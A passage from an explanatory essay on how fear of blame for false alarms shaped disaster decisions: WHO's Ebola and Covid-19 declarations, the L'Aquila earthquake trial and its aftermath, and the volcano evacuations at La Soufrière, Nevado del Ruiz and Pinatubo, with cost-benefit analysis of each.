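Flynn warned that people might ignore health authorities in a worse pandemic. Yet he also wanted European governments to take "a more critical stand" on future pandemic warnings, which amounts to asking them to raise their alarm threshold. Some people believe WHO raised its own threshold and that people in West Africa died as a result.

WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on March 23, 2014. By mid-April, its own experts were warning that they saw only "the tip of an iceberg". Chan did not declare an international emergency until August 8, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The death toll later passed 10,000, according to CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*, an AP investigation based on internal documents.

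The best evidence that the backlash mattered comes from the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts appointed by Chan. In its final report that July, the panel listed the earlier criticism of WHO over H1N1 among more than a dozen causes of the delay, but cited no document or witness for this. The panel's first report, published in May as WHO's *Ebola Interim Assessment Panel* (2015), had a shorter list that didn't mention H1N1.

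The internal documents point to other reasons. On June 4, staff in Africa suggested declaring an emergency. Sylvie Briand, who ran the department for epidemic diseases, replied that it wouldn't help control the outbreak and might harm the countries involved. On June 10 she, Fukuda and others told Chan that even convening an emergency committee "could be seen as a hostile act". They also worried about disrupting the pilgrimage to Mecca. None of the passages CBS News quotes mentions H1N1.

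That silence isn't strong evidence, because officials seldom write down that they are afraid of looking foolish again. Fukuda had defended the H1N1 declaration at the Council of Europe, and Gregory Hartl, a WHO spokesman, had defended it in the press. In 2014 Hartl publicly asked whether 130 suspected and confirmed Ebola cases justified disrupting a region's economy. Both men had reason to remember the H1N1 backlash, but we can only infer that it affected them.

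WHO denied that politics played any role, according to CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*. That denial is hard to reconcile with the June memo. Briand also told AP that for developing countries such a declaration was like signing "a death warrant".

Her fear for their economies proved justified. After the declaration, more than 40 countries imposed travel or trade restrictions that WHO had not recommended. The restrictions also made it harder for medical staff and supplies to reach the outbreak. In the flood example's terms, WHO held back partly because of C, the real cost of raising the alarm, which would have fallen on some of the world's poorest countries. The prospect of angering their governments was closer to F, the blame that WHO itself would face.

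WHO was also short of staff and money. Its budget had fallen after the 2008 financial crisis, and its outbreak department shrank by about a fifth in 2013. It was dealing with polio and the respiratory disease MERS at the same time. Guinea's health ministry shared only confirmed cases, which hid the true size of the outbreak. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had also been small enough to contain.

WHO's handling of polio and MERS also counts against the idea that H1N1 had made it afraid to raise any alarm. In May 2014 it declared an international emergency over polio. By July 2015 Chan had convened the emergency committee on MERS nine times without declaring one, according to Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015). The polio declaration is weaker evidence, because the disease was familiar and WHO had long campaigned to eradicate it. But Chan could have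 convened a committee on Ebola months earlier without declaring an emergency, as she had for MERS. The H1N1 backlash may have contributed to the delay over Ebola, but there is much stronger evidence that WHO feared angering governments and harming their economies.

### Whether it delayed the Covid-19 declaration

The delay over Covid-19 was much shorter. WHO's emergency committee met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency. It met again on January 30, and WHO declared an emergency that day. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed these events in 2021, thought WHO could have declared one at the first meeting. If so, the backlash against the H1N1 declaration can't have delayed this one by more than about eight days.

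WHO's statement after the first meeting gives other reasons for waiting. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency because there were few cases abroad and the rules allowed only a full emergency or none. AP obtained recordings of internal meetings that month in which WHO officials complained that China was not giving them enough data. WHO also had a reason to act sooner, because by then it had failed over Ebola.

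Memories of 2009 could more easily explain why WHO waited until March 11 to call Covid-19 a pandemic. That word had caused the trouble over H1N1, and WHO had since dropped the six-phase scale. But the word no longer had any formal effect, and WHO had issued its official alarm six weeks earlier. Many governments did little in February, and we can't blame that on WHO's choice of words without evidence that they were waiting for it to say "pandemic".

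## What were the L'Aquila scientists tried for?

In October 2012 an Italian judge sentenced six scientists and a civil protection official to six years in prison for manslaughter. This was much harsher than what officials had faced over swine flu, when one lost his post in 1977, partly because of the disease, and a French minister was ridiculed in 2010. The seven had met in the city of L'Aquila to discuss a series of small tremors, less than a week before an earthquake killed 309 people there.

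Prosecutors accused the seven defendants of assessing the earthquake risk in an "approximate, generic and ineffective" way and of giving the public "incomplete, imprecise and contradictory" information. The full indictment appears in the trial judgment, Tribunale di L'Aquila (2012). According to the prosecutor, some of the victims died because the experts had persuaded them to stay indoors. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, pointed out that the prosecution never accused the defendants of failing to predict anything. The case still became famous as the one in which scientists went to prison for failing to predict an earthquake, though all seven stayed free while they appealed.

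If courts punish experts for failing to predict disasters, experts are safest warning all the time, but if the offense is unfounded reassurance, they can protect themselves by admitting uncertainty.

### A meeting to calm people down

Small earthquakes had been shaking the area since mid-2008. There were about 50 in January 2009, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March, according to *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (Crispi, 2018), a legal analysis of the case. Giampaolo Giuliani, a local technician, was measuring radon, a gas that seeps out of the ground, and announced that a strong earthquake was close. Geologists considered his method unsound, but people were already frightened. On March 30 a magnitude 4.1 tremor, the strongest so far, struck the city. The same day, the regional civil protection office said in a press release that it expected no more tremors, although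 nobody could have known whether more would come.

Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national Civil Protection Department, called a meeting in L'Aquila for the next day. He invited members of the Major Risks Commission, the government's scientific advisers on disasters. His department announced that it aimed to give local people all the information scientists had. But in a private telephone call, on a line police had tapped, he told Daniela Stati, the regional minister for civil protection, that the message should be to "reassure people", as AGI (2016) reported. Eos reports that he described the meeting as a "media move".

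So fear of a false alarm shaped the meeting before it began. Bertolaso wanted to stop an alarm that someone else had raised, and was not deciding whether to raise one himself. He may have feared blame for a panic, or wanted to spare people sleepless nights over a worthless prediction. The recorded words fit both motives, but they show that he had chosen the message before the experts discussed the evidence.

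His deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, delivered that message a few minutes before the meeting. He told a reporter from a local station, TV Uno, that there was no danger. He said the scientific community kept confirming to him that the situation was favourable, because the tremors were continually discharging energy. The reporter suggested having a good glass of wine in the meantime, and De Bernardinis recommended a Montepulciano.

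Most experts say the energy claim was false, according to Eos. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases roughly 2,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.1, so even hundreds of small tremors release very little of that energy. The interview aired after the meeting, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, and viewers could easily have taken it for the experts' conclusion.

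The official minutes are more cautious, describing a strong earthquake like the one of 1703 as improbable in the short term but impossible to rule out. But the participants signed them only on the afternoon of April 6, after the earthquake had left the city in ruins. A department employee had typed up a fuller draft from her notes on April 1, which includes the idea that the tremors were usefully discharging energy. Stati testified that she had asked several times what to tell the public, and that De Bernardinis and others told her she could reassure people.

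Christian Del Pinto, a seismologist with civil protection in the neighbouring region of Molise, sat in on the discussion. He heard the experts say that tremors much stronger than magnitude 4 were unlikely, and telephoned his manager to disagree. He said the experts could have made the same argument a week earlier about tremors stronger than 2.8, the highest magnitude until then, and been wrong. He asked how they could know that a magnitude 5 would not come the following week.

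Three more interviews followed the meeting. Franco Barberi, the volcanologist who had chaired it, said that swarms of tremors very rarely turn into something worse but that nobody could rule out a stronger one. De Bernardinis, talking to TV Uno again, said that no prediction was possible and that his department kept asking for money to strengthen public buildings, especially schools. The mayor, Massimo Cialente, said there should be no risk at all to the structure of buildings. His interviewer brought up "procurato allarme", the Italian offence of causing a false alarm, and asked what he would do if a scientist rang to say that an earthquake would devastate L'Aquila in eight hours. Cialente replied that such decisions could be lonely, as when he had to decide whether to close the schools because it might snow, but that nobody could predict earthquakes.

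Two tremors of about magnitude 4 shook the city on the night of April 5, at 10:48 p.m. and 12:39 a.m. Local people customarily went outside after a strong tremor in case a worse one followed, and parents taught their children to do the same. Many stayed inside that night, and the magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m.

### From seven convictions to one

The indictment covered 37 of the 309 deaths, those where the prosecutor thought he could show that reassurance had kept the victim at home. The Tribunale di L'Aquila found no such link for some of them, and the appeal concerned 29.

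| Year | Six scientists | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Guilty: six years each | De Bernardinis guilty: six years |
| 2014 | Acquitted on appeal | De Bernardinis guilty over 13 deaths and cleared over 16: two years, suspended |
| 2015 | Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, confirms the acquittals | It also confirms De Bernardinis's conviction |
| 2016 | | Bertolaso acquitted in a separate trial |

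The trial judge, Marco Billi, accepted that nobody can predict the date, place or strength of an earthquake, but he thought the experts could still have analysed the risk properly and had done so only superficially. He gave them sentences two years longer than the prosecutor had asked for. He considered the defendants especially guilty because of their "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media operation, according to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*.

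Legal scholars criticized this reasoning. They asked how the experts could have foreseen the damage an earthquake would do if nobody can foresee the earthquake itself. One critic, whom Crispi quotes, called the case a trial of science without the science. Billi appointed no independent seismologists to tell him what the defendants could have known in March 2009.

The hardest thing to prove was that an official's statement had caused a death. The statement had to change what a person believed, the belief had to keep that person indoors, and the building had to collapse. For each victim, the court considered whether the message had reassured them, whether it was the deciding reason they stayed indoors, and whether they would otherwise still have been outside at 3:32, almost three hours after the last strong tremor.

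Billi connected the statement with the decision by relying on an anthropologist's theory about how authorities shape the behaviour of groups, which he treated as a scientific law. The appeal judges rejected the theory because nobody had properly tested it. They relied instead on the common experience that people usually take notice when officials backed by scientists tell them they are safe. They then looked for evidence that each victim had been in the habit of going outside, had heard De Bernardinis's words and had changed the habit because of them. The defence argued that adults decide for themselves whether to leave the house, but the Court of Cassation accepted the appeal judges' method.

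Their other main question was who had spoken to the public. They decided that the meeting had not been a formal session of the commission, so they had to judge each participant on what he personally had said. The scientists' invitation did not mention communication, and informing the public was the job of civil protection. Barberi had told television viewers only that earthquakes were unpredictable, and no witness said that his interview had influenced anyone. De Bernardinis, who was not an expert in seismology, had spoken about it before hearing from the experts, and he didn't correct himself at the press conference afterwards. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reported that the highest court agreed.

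This division of blame is convenient for the scientists. Billi had faulted them for not challenging the energy claim when Barberi raised it at the meeting. The appeal judges replied that the scientists could not be responsible for something they never discussed (Cartlidge, 2015, *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*). But Stati remembered hearing the claim there and nobody contesting it, and the draft minutes support her memory that it was raised. The scientists also knew that a politician in the room was about to speak to reporters. Leaving a false and comforting idea uncorrected in those circumstances was a serious lapse, whether or not it was a crime.

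Lucy Jones, a seismologist who advised the US Geological Survey, told Physics World that the acquittals seemed appropriate because the scientists' analysis had been technically correct, but that seismologists should not feel vindicated. In her view, a correct forecast is not good if people can't use it, and scientists have to take responsibility for how others communicate their forecasts.

De Bernardinis's conviction has its critics too. Crispi argues that the appeal judges proved only that he could have foreseen people feeling reassured, when manslaughter required him to foresee their deaths. The judges said that he could not have ruled out a strong earthquake, but that is true in L'Aquila on any day and does not make an earthquake foreseeable. The objection would be decisive if he had kept quiet, but he had said on television that there was no danger, which amounted to ruling out a strong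 earthquake.

Luck still played a large part. If the tremors had died away in April 2009, as most swarms do, nobody would have investigated De Bernardinis for giving the same interview. A manslaughter charge requires a death, so criminal law deliberately takes outcomes into account, even though psychologists consider it a bias to judge decisions by their outcomes.

Bertolaso, who had ordered the meeting, was tried separately. ANSA reported his acquittal on September 30, 2016, and according to AGI the court found nothing criminal in his call to Stati. The deputy who had appeared on camera was therefore the only person with a final conviction, and he was held responsible for 13 of the 309 deaths, or about 4%.

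Civil courts have since divided the responsibility differently. According to VelvetMag (2022), a L'Aquila court ruling on one collapsed building assigned 40% of the fault to the late builder's heirs, 15% to each of two ministries, and the remaining 30% to the victims, for imprudently staying indoors after the second tremor. The mother of one dead student, herself a lawyer, asked how that could be right when the highest court had upheld a conviction over the official reassurance. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) reports that judges in another case refused compensation to students' families, finding no proof that any expert other than De Bernardinis had set out to calm the public.

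### Whether the odds justified an evacuation

Seismologists have calculated whether an alarm would have been worth its cost, which none of these courts did. In *Are short-term evacuations warranted?*, van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) combined the chance of an earthquake in L'Aquila with the losses it would cause and the cost of evacuation. They concluded that evacuation is "rarely cost-effective". The tremors had made a large earthquake much more likely than usual, but still too unlikely to justify emptying even vulnerable buildings. The seismologists recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

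Six years later, a team that included one of the same researchers reached the opposite result. Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, added a second signal, the ratio of small tremors to larger ones. Normally an area has about ten times as many earthquakes above magnitude 2 as above magnitude 3, ten times as many above 3 as above 4, and so on. Seismologists describe this pattern with the b value, which is 1 when the ratio is ten to one. When they squeeze rock in a laboratory, the b value falls as the rock nears breaking, meaning a bigger share of the cracks are large.

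In L'Aquila the b value fell from 1.0 to 0.66 in the last week before the earthquake. That drop raises the expected share of earthquakes above magnitude 1.3 that reach 6.3 from one in 100,000 to about one in 2,000.

| What the forecast takes into account | Chance of a magnitude 6.3 or larger within a day, just before April 6 |
|---|---|
| Long-term average only | About 0.0002% |
| Recent tremors, in two standard models | 0.005% to 0.01% |
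| Recent tremors and the falling b value | About 0.45% |

(The article prints the first figure as 0.002%, which must be a slip. It also says that such earthquakes recur about every 1,200 years and that the last figure is more than 1,000 times the first, and both statements imply 0.0002%.)

Gulia and colleagues valued a life at $1 million and considered several prices for an evacuation, including $50 per person per day. At that price the cost-loss ratio is 0.005%, so people should leave when their chance of dying that day is above 1 in 20,000. If the chance of the earthquake is 0.01%, leaving is worthwhile only for people in buildings where at least half the occupants would die. If the chance is 0.45%, it is worthwhile even where about 1 in 90 would die. For people in the most fragile houses, such as those built of dry stone or adobe, the risk of dying rose above 1 in 20,000 three days before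 the earthquake.

The two studies therefore use the same method but different probabilities. The result also depends on the value assigned to a human life. At $5 million, even the 0.01% forecast would justify leaving a building where an earthquake would kill one in ten occupants.

The higher figure is partly due to hindsight. Gulia and colleagues used only tremors that had already happened at each date, which is a fair way to reconstruct a forecast. But they counted tremors within 20 kilometres of the point where the main earthquake later began, and nobody knew that location in March 2009. They also used an earthquake catalogue that other researchers finished in 2013, and they chose this swarm because it had ended in disaster. To judge how well a falling b value warns of a large earthquake, we'd also need to know how often it falls without one following. They say other researchers should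 test the method on many past swarms, including harmless ones, and then on future ones, before anybody relies on it.

Suppose the chance of such an earthquake that day really was 0.45%. A government that evacuated people at those odds could expect about 220 days of evacuation for each day the earthquake came. So I don't think anyone can fairly blame the seven for not ordering an evacuation.

But the prosecution's case didn't depend on an evacuation. After strong tremors, many people in L'Aquila were already going outside and spending a cold hour or two in the street. The experts only needed to tell them to keep doing this. It was so little trouble that the advice was probably worth giving even at a probability of 0.01%. The cost-benefit studies don't justify telling people there was no danger.

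The appeal judges, however, wrote that there had been no reason to think the swarm raised the risk, because scientists had taken that idea seriously only since L'Aquila. This seems wrong, since Gulia and colleagues cite estimates from 1989 and 1994 that an earthquake typically has a few percent chance of setting off a larger one. Francesco Mulargia, a seismologist who sat on the Major Risks Commission in 2015, told Cartlidge that 99 swarms in 100 lead to no large earthquake, but that a swarm is still an important warning sign. Japan now issues its megaquake advisories when the odds are about the same.

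### The night in Garfagnana

On January 31, 2013, three months after the convictions, a mayor in Garfagnana decided to evacuate a town centre after a week of tremors. Garfagnana is a hilly part of Tuscany where an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 had struck in 1920. Fear spread to the surrounding towns. Local authorities advised thousands of people to sleep in their cars or in school buildings, and staff emptied hospitals and care homes. No earthquake came, and everyone went home the next day.

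Franco Gabrielli, who had succeeded Bertolaso as head of civil protection, called the alarm "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". In the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?*, his spokeswoman, Francesca Maffini, said that scientists who thought a risk lay between zero and 40% would now report 40%, even if they believed it was closer to zero. She said they were protecting themselves, which she found understandable.

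The simple model of blame predicts this. If the prospect of prison raises an expert's penalty for a missed warning from 7 to 70, while her penalty for a false alarm stays at 3, her threshold for warning drops from 30% to about 4%. Exaggerating a probability has the same effect as lowering the threshold, but someone else gives the order.

Still, Gabrielli's explanation is only one of several. He ran the department whose former deputy head had just received a six-year prison sentence, so he had a reason to dislike the verdict. The people who told residents to leave were mayors, and the judge in L'Aquila had not convicted any mayor. Stefano Gresta, then president of the national geophysics institute, agreed that the convictions had made a big impression on scientists, but he also thought something had gone wrong as their assessment passed from one level of government to the next. One council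 had told residents on Twitter to sleep away from home, and the alarm grew from there. Also, 309 people had died in L'Aquila less than four years earlier, and a mayor who remembered that might have told people to leave even if nobody had stood trial.

The false alarm may not have done much harm to healthy people. Anne Thornley-Bennett, who spent the night out with her family in the town of Barga, said the people she knew hadn't really minded. Council staff brought hundreds of plastic chairs at two in the morning, and her children had a wonderful time. Moving hospital patients in January could have done more harm, but the BBC doesn't report how they fared.

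### Whether Italian experts changed their advice

The evidence that Italian scientists exaggerated risks comes mostly from remarks like Maffini's, made within about six months of the 2012 verdict. The appeal court's acquittals in 2014 removed much of the reason to exaggerate. If fear of prison was causing the warnings, they should have become less frequent after that. Testing this would require comparing Italian earthquake advice over many years, as Brooks and Correia did for American tornado warnings, and allowing for how often earthquakes occurred.

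There is better reason to expect that experts who understand the final rulings will say less in public and keep to what they can prove, though they won't necessarily warn more. Under those rulings, a scientist who gives the authorities a careful opinion and lets them speak to the public is fairly safe, while an official who reassures the public is not. In early 2013, Gresta was already describing his colleagues' role as "exclusively limited to our results and interpretations".

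That would prevent another interview like De Bernardinis's, but it could also leave frightened people with nobody to explain a small and uncertain risk. In March 2009 Giuliani filled that gap. An international commission set up after the earthquake proposed agreeing on actions and probability thresholds in advance, which would at least give officials something to say. Jones wanted scientists to communicate better rather than stop communicating. Ian Main, a seismologist at the University of Edinburgh, told Scientific American that the threat of prosecution would discourage scientists from giving an honest opinion.

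## Did fear of a false alarm delay volcano evacuations?

Volcanoes usually give more warning than earthquakes. A dormant volcano often shakes the ground and releases steam for weeks or months before it erupts. But sometimes it goes quiet again without erupting. Officials may wait too long if they want to be sure, but if they act on the first signs, they may have to keep thousands of people out of their homes for months. Of three crises between 1976 and 1991, one ended as a false alarm, one as a missed warning and one as a correct warning.

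| | La Soufrière, Guadeloupe, 1976 | Nevado del Ruiz, Colombia, 1985 | Pinatubo, Philippines, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | A year of earthquakes, then steam explosions | A year of earthquakes and a small eruption | Ten weeks of steam explosions, earthquakes and gas |
| Who advised | Scientists who disagreed in public | Colombia's geology institute and foreign experts | Philippine and American volcanologists |
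| Who decided | The prefect, who represented the French state | National, regional and local officials | Governors, mayors and American commanders |
| Evacuation | About 73,000 people, for four to six months | A few families left on their own | More than 65,000 people by the day of the eruption |
| Result | No large eruption and no deaths | About 23,000 deaths | A huge eruption and about 400 deaths |
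| Who got the blame | The authorities and the rival scientists | The government and local officials | The scientists mostly won praise |

In a steam explosion, hot rock boils groundwater, and the steam blasts out old rock and ash. An eruption of magma, or molten rock, is more dangerous because it can send clouds of hot gas and ash racing down the slopes.

### An evacuation without an eruption

Earthquakes under La Soufrière, on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, became more frequent in July 1975. On July 8, 1976, a steam explosion darkened the sky for 20 minutes, and about 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. Two days later the prefect asked them to go back to normal life. Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014) compiled this timeline in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*.

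Scientists needed to know whether magma was rising. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of the Institut de Physique du Globe in Paris, said in July that there was none. He reassured the prefect and left for Ecuador, recommending that the prefect call John Tomblin, a volcanologist based in Trinidad, if activity increased. It did, and on August 10 Tomblin estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, which makes the overall chance of a large eruption 12.5%.

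Two days later, scientists reported that 40% of an ash sample was fresh volcanic glass, which would mean new magma was near the surface. On August 15 Tomblin and two French colleagues told officials that the process was "irreversible" and that everyone in the danger zone had to leave. By nine that evening about 73,000 people had left without injury, and about 2,000 had refused to go. The next day the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. Tomblin's figures from the week before had implied that a large eruption was unlikely.

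If fear of blame affected the prefect, it probably made him act sooner. France's president had visited in May and asked for a policy of zero risk, so a missed warning would have hurt a prefect's career far more than a false alarm. People also remembered the 1902 eruption of Mount Pelée on nearby Martinique, the deadliest of the twentieth century. The prefect couldn't wait for the last signs before an eruption. Beauducel and Besson (2008), in *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)*, note that a full evacuation needed three days, and nobody knew whether there would be that much warning.

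Tazieff came back on August 29 and contradicted the scientists who had advised the evacuation. The next day he went to the summit with Claude Allègre, the new director of the Paris institute, and others, and was injured by an explosion there. On August 31 he said that people could safely return to work during the day. Two weeks later a report by Allègre and a colleague ruled out any optimistic reading of the evidence. The quarrel between Tazieff and Allègre lasted into October and damaged the reputation of scientists on the island.

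The glass that had been mistaken for fresh came from the deposits of an eruption in about 1530. On September 20, Allègre told the prefect that the ash contained no new glass. On October 27 the institute's scientific board nevertheless dismissed Tazieff as head of its observatories. The same day, the prefect reopened the evacuated capital, Basse-Terre, for daytime visits without a permit.

Tazieff was right that no large eruption was coming, but he may have been wrong about the reason. The more widely accepted explanation today is that magma did rise and then stalled. He was also too confident that low gas emissions meant safety. In April 1980, six weeks before the major eruption of Mount St. Helens in the United States, he concluded from its low gas emissions that it would not erupt seriously.

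In November an international committee endorsed the August evacuation and recommended that people go home. Its members included Franco Barberi, who chaired the L'Aquila meeting 33 years later. Most residents had returned by mid-December. The evacuation cost about $342 million, or roughly 60% of Guadeloupe's annual output, not counting livestock and uninsured belongings.

Many islanders still think that officials exaggerated the danger for political reasons, according to *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015). They had some grounds for suspicion, because the government had planned before the crisis to move the banana port from Basse-Terre to Pointe-à-Pitre, the island's commercial centre, and the evacuation helped it do so.

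### The odds in August 1976

In 2007 seven volcanologists tried to work out how strong the evidence of 1976 had been. Each estimated many probabilities, such as the chance of detecting sulphur dioxide if magma was rising and if it wasn't. Hincks and colleagues combined the answers in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that uses probabilities to link hidden causes to visible signs. They then entered what observers had reported at each stage of the crisis.

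The network's estimate for August 31 was a 50% chance of no eruption in the next three months and about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption or blast. Hincks and colleagues conclude that the decision to evacuate was "rational and defensible", and that the evidence did not justify how certain some scientists were at the time.

The 40% figure is for two weeks after the evacuation, and it depends partly on the mistaken report of fresh glass. Officials had reason to believe that report, so it is fair to include it when judging them. The middle estimate was already about 30% for July 9, soon after the first explosion, and slightly lower for August 13. A few days before that explosion, though, the network's estimate was below 1%. Such a large jump suggests that the result depends heavily on how the experts judged a few signs.

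Hincks and colleagues say that some of their estimates may be too high, and that seven experts is close to the minimum for the method. The seven included Hincks and colleagues themselves, some of whom knew the crisis well. The experts used only observations from 1976, but admitted they couldn't forget what volcanologists had learned since.

Evacuating could be justified at a probability below 40%. At Tomblin's 12.5%, spending $342 million was worthwhile if it would prevent more than $2.7 billion in losses in a large eruption. If such an eruption would have killed one in ten of the evacuees, the break-even value is about $375,000 per life, in 1976 dollars, before counting any damage the evacuation could have prevented.

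It is harder to say whether people had to stay away so long. The best evidence for magma had been discredited by September 20, yet most residents of the capital could not sleep at home until December. The prefect did reopen safer districts in stages, and the network's estimate stayed high until the end of November. But ending an evacuation also exposes an official to blame. If the volcano had erupted a week after he sent people home, his action would have led to their deaths, and omission bias would have made that look worse than if he had never evacuated them.

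### The warnings before Armero

Nevado del Ruiz is a Colombian volcano with an ice cap. When it erupts, hot ash can melt the ice and send a lahar, a fast flow of mud and rock, down the river valleys. A lahar killed about 1,000 people in 1845, and the town of Armero later grew on the ground it had covered.

Climbers began reporting tremors and plumes of gas in late 1984. In March 1985 John Tomblin, who had advised on Guadeloupe and now worked for the United Nations disaster relief office, inspected the volcano. He recommended installing seismographs, mapping the danger and preparing an evacuation plan. The first four seismographs were installed that July. In August they recorded between 5 and 20 earthquakes a day, and Colombia's geology institute, INGEOMINAS, noted that about a quarter of such episodes worldwide had accompanied a large eruption.

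A small eruption on September 11 finally got the government's attention. On October 7 INGEOMINAS finished a preliminary hazard map that showed mud covering all of Armero. The accompanying report gave a 100% chance of catastrophic lahars if the volcano erupted. The US National Research Council, which sent a team to Colombia after the disaster, describes these preparations in *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, a chapter of its 1991 report.

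Colombia's Congress accused INGEOMINAS and the civil defence agency of frightening the public with their warnings. Members of Congress and local officials feared that people would panic if they knew the real risk. The Council's team found no evidence that the warnings had frightened anyone. The agencies kept working despite the criticism, and volunteers went from house to house counting the people who lived beside the rivers, though the volunteers knew little about lahars.

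On November 13, a little after 3 p.m., the volcano threw up a column of ash. It began falling on Armero two hours later. The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) reconstructs the evening from accounts that don't always agree:

- At 5 p.m. the emergency committee in the regional capital, Ibagué, met and named Armero among the towns that should prepare to evacuate.
- At about 6 p.m. a priest in Armero reassured people at mass. Radio announcers also reportedly told them to stay calm and indoors.
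- At about 7:30 p.m. the Red Cross in Ibagué reportedly radioed its Armero office to order an evacuation. A storm was knocking out the town's electricity.
- Just after 9 p.m. the main eruption began.
- At about 9:45 p.m. the regional civil defence director learned of it and tried to radio Armero to order an evacuation. He couldn't get through.
- Some time after 11 p.m. the mud arrived.

According to some interviewers, the mayor was telling someone over his ham radio that he didn't think there was much danger when the mud swept him away. He reportedly thought mud moved slowly and would leave him plenty of time. The Council thinks that local officials had up to an hour and three-quarters to raise a general alarm, and that many townspeople could have walked to safety in under 30 minutes.

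### Whether Colombia refused to risk a false alarm

The American geologist Barry Voight gives the best-known explanation in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (1990). He found that the government had mostly acted responsibly but would not bear "the economic or political costs of early evacuation or a false alarm". Scientists had foreseen the danger but could not say exactly when it would come, so in his view the government took a calculated risk.

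His phrase covers both the cost of moving people (C) and the blame for moving them needlessly (F). A government that hesitates over the cost may be trying to spend public money well. The criticism from Congress is the best evidence that blame mattered too, because it shows that officials could get into trouble merely for describing the danger.

On financial grounds, the refusal to evacuate Armero looks hard to defend. The Guadeloupe evacuation had cost about $4,700 per person, and at that price, moving Armero's roughly 27,000 people would have cost about $127 million. If there was a 25% chance of a lahar that would kill 22,000 of them, evacuating would have saved 5,500 lives on average, at about $23,000 each. The real cost would probably have been lower, because Colombia was poorer than Guadeloupe.

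But INGEOMINAS's 25% figure had no date attached. Two months passed between the September eruption and the disaster, and it could easily have been six, with farmers drifting back to their fields. People could also have waited to leave until the volcano erupted again, which would have been much less disruptive than leaving in September. The mud took about two hours to reach Armero. Warning the town in that time required someone to see the eruption and a reliable way to pass on the news, but no forecast. If the evacuation had proved unnecessary, people would have lost part of a night's sleep.

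Voight's finding explains why nobody evacuated Armero in October better than it explains why people were still in bed at 11 p.m. on November 13. By then, officials in Ibagué were no longer holding back for fear of a false alarm. They had advised preparing to evacuate and, by most accounts, had tried to order it. People stayed because the radio link failed and the mayor did not understand what a lahar was. The National Research Council concludes in *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991) that Armero's officials never recognised the danger the town was in.

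Voight himself blames several errors, including indecision and bureaucratic short-sightedness. A meeting to decide how local officials would warn the public was scheduled for November 15, two days after the eruption. A Colombian volcanologist told Flórez and Garzón that the country had no institution responsible for volcanoes in 1985. A civil defence booklet published that year covered about a dozen hazards but not volcanoes. An attack on the country's supreme court shortly before the eruption had also distracted the government.

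Fear of a false alarm may still have contributed to these failures. Officials who worry about causing panic are less likely to hold a practice evacuation or describe a lahar in frightening detail, and Armero needed both. But inexperience would have had the same effect, since few people prepare for something that hasn't happened in 140 years.

The disaster cost Colombia about $713 million, or 2% of its annual output, according to Consorseguros' *Management of volcanic hazard in Colombia*. Adjusted for inflation, that is only slightly more than France's evacuation of Guadeloupe cost. An official who looked only at the money might have thought the two errors about equally bad.

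### Pinatubo and the scientists' fear of being wrong

Pinatubo, on the Philippine island of Luzon, had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions began on April 2, 1991. The next day a missionary, Sister Emma Fondevilla, led a group of villagers to report the explosions to the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology. The institute's director, Raymundo Punongbayan, called in a team from the US Geological Survey. Team member John Ewert told Eos that a big part of the job was persuading people that Pinatubo was a volcano at all. Some residents accused the scientists of lying for money or political reasons.

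Punongbayan drew evacuation zones as circles around the summit. On June 7 his institute recommended evacuating everyone within 10 kilometres. The radius grew to 20 kilometres and, by June 14, to 30, a zone that would have included perhaps 400,000 people. It reached 40 kilometres during the main eruption.

Clark, a large American air base, was 14 kilometres from the volcano, just outside the first circle. Two American volcanologists, Chris Newhall and Jack Lockwood, had flown to Hawaii to show US Pacific commanders a film of what eruptions can do, so that people could leave the base quickly if they had to. On June 8 the scientists were still debating whether to include Clark in the evacuation. Its residents were soon evacuated too, but the scientists' operations centre stayed in an empty apartment on the base.

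The volcano exploded on June 15 in one of the largest eruptions of the century. Between 350 and 400 people died that day. The two geological agencies estimate that the evacuations saved between 5,000 and 20,000 lives.

Thirty years later, Newhall (2021) listed the ways it could have gone wrong in *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't*. If Fondevilla's group had waited, the scientists would have lost days or weeks. The American aid agency, which had to approve and pay for the Geological Survey's trip, refused at first, and the US ambassador needed two weeks to persuade it. Communist guerrillas controlled the upper slopes and might have stopped the scientists from installing instruments. Another volcano, Taal, was also restless, and an eruption there would have kept Punongbayan's small staff busy.

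The signals were also ambiguous. Sulphur dioxide emissions rose tenfold in late May, then collapsed. The team treated the drop as a temporary oddity, perhaps caused by the rising magma cooling and sealing its own outer layer, but they could have read it as a sign that the magma had stalled. Newhall says groundwater could also have absorbed the gas, and that volcanologists now see such a sudden drop as a warning sign. When magma reached the surface on June 7, it oozed out without exploding, and for a few days people doubted the scientists.

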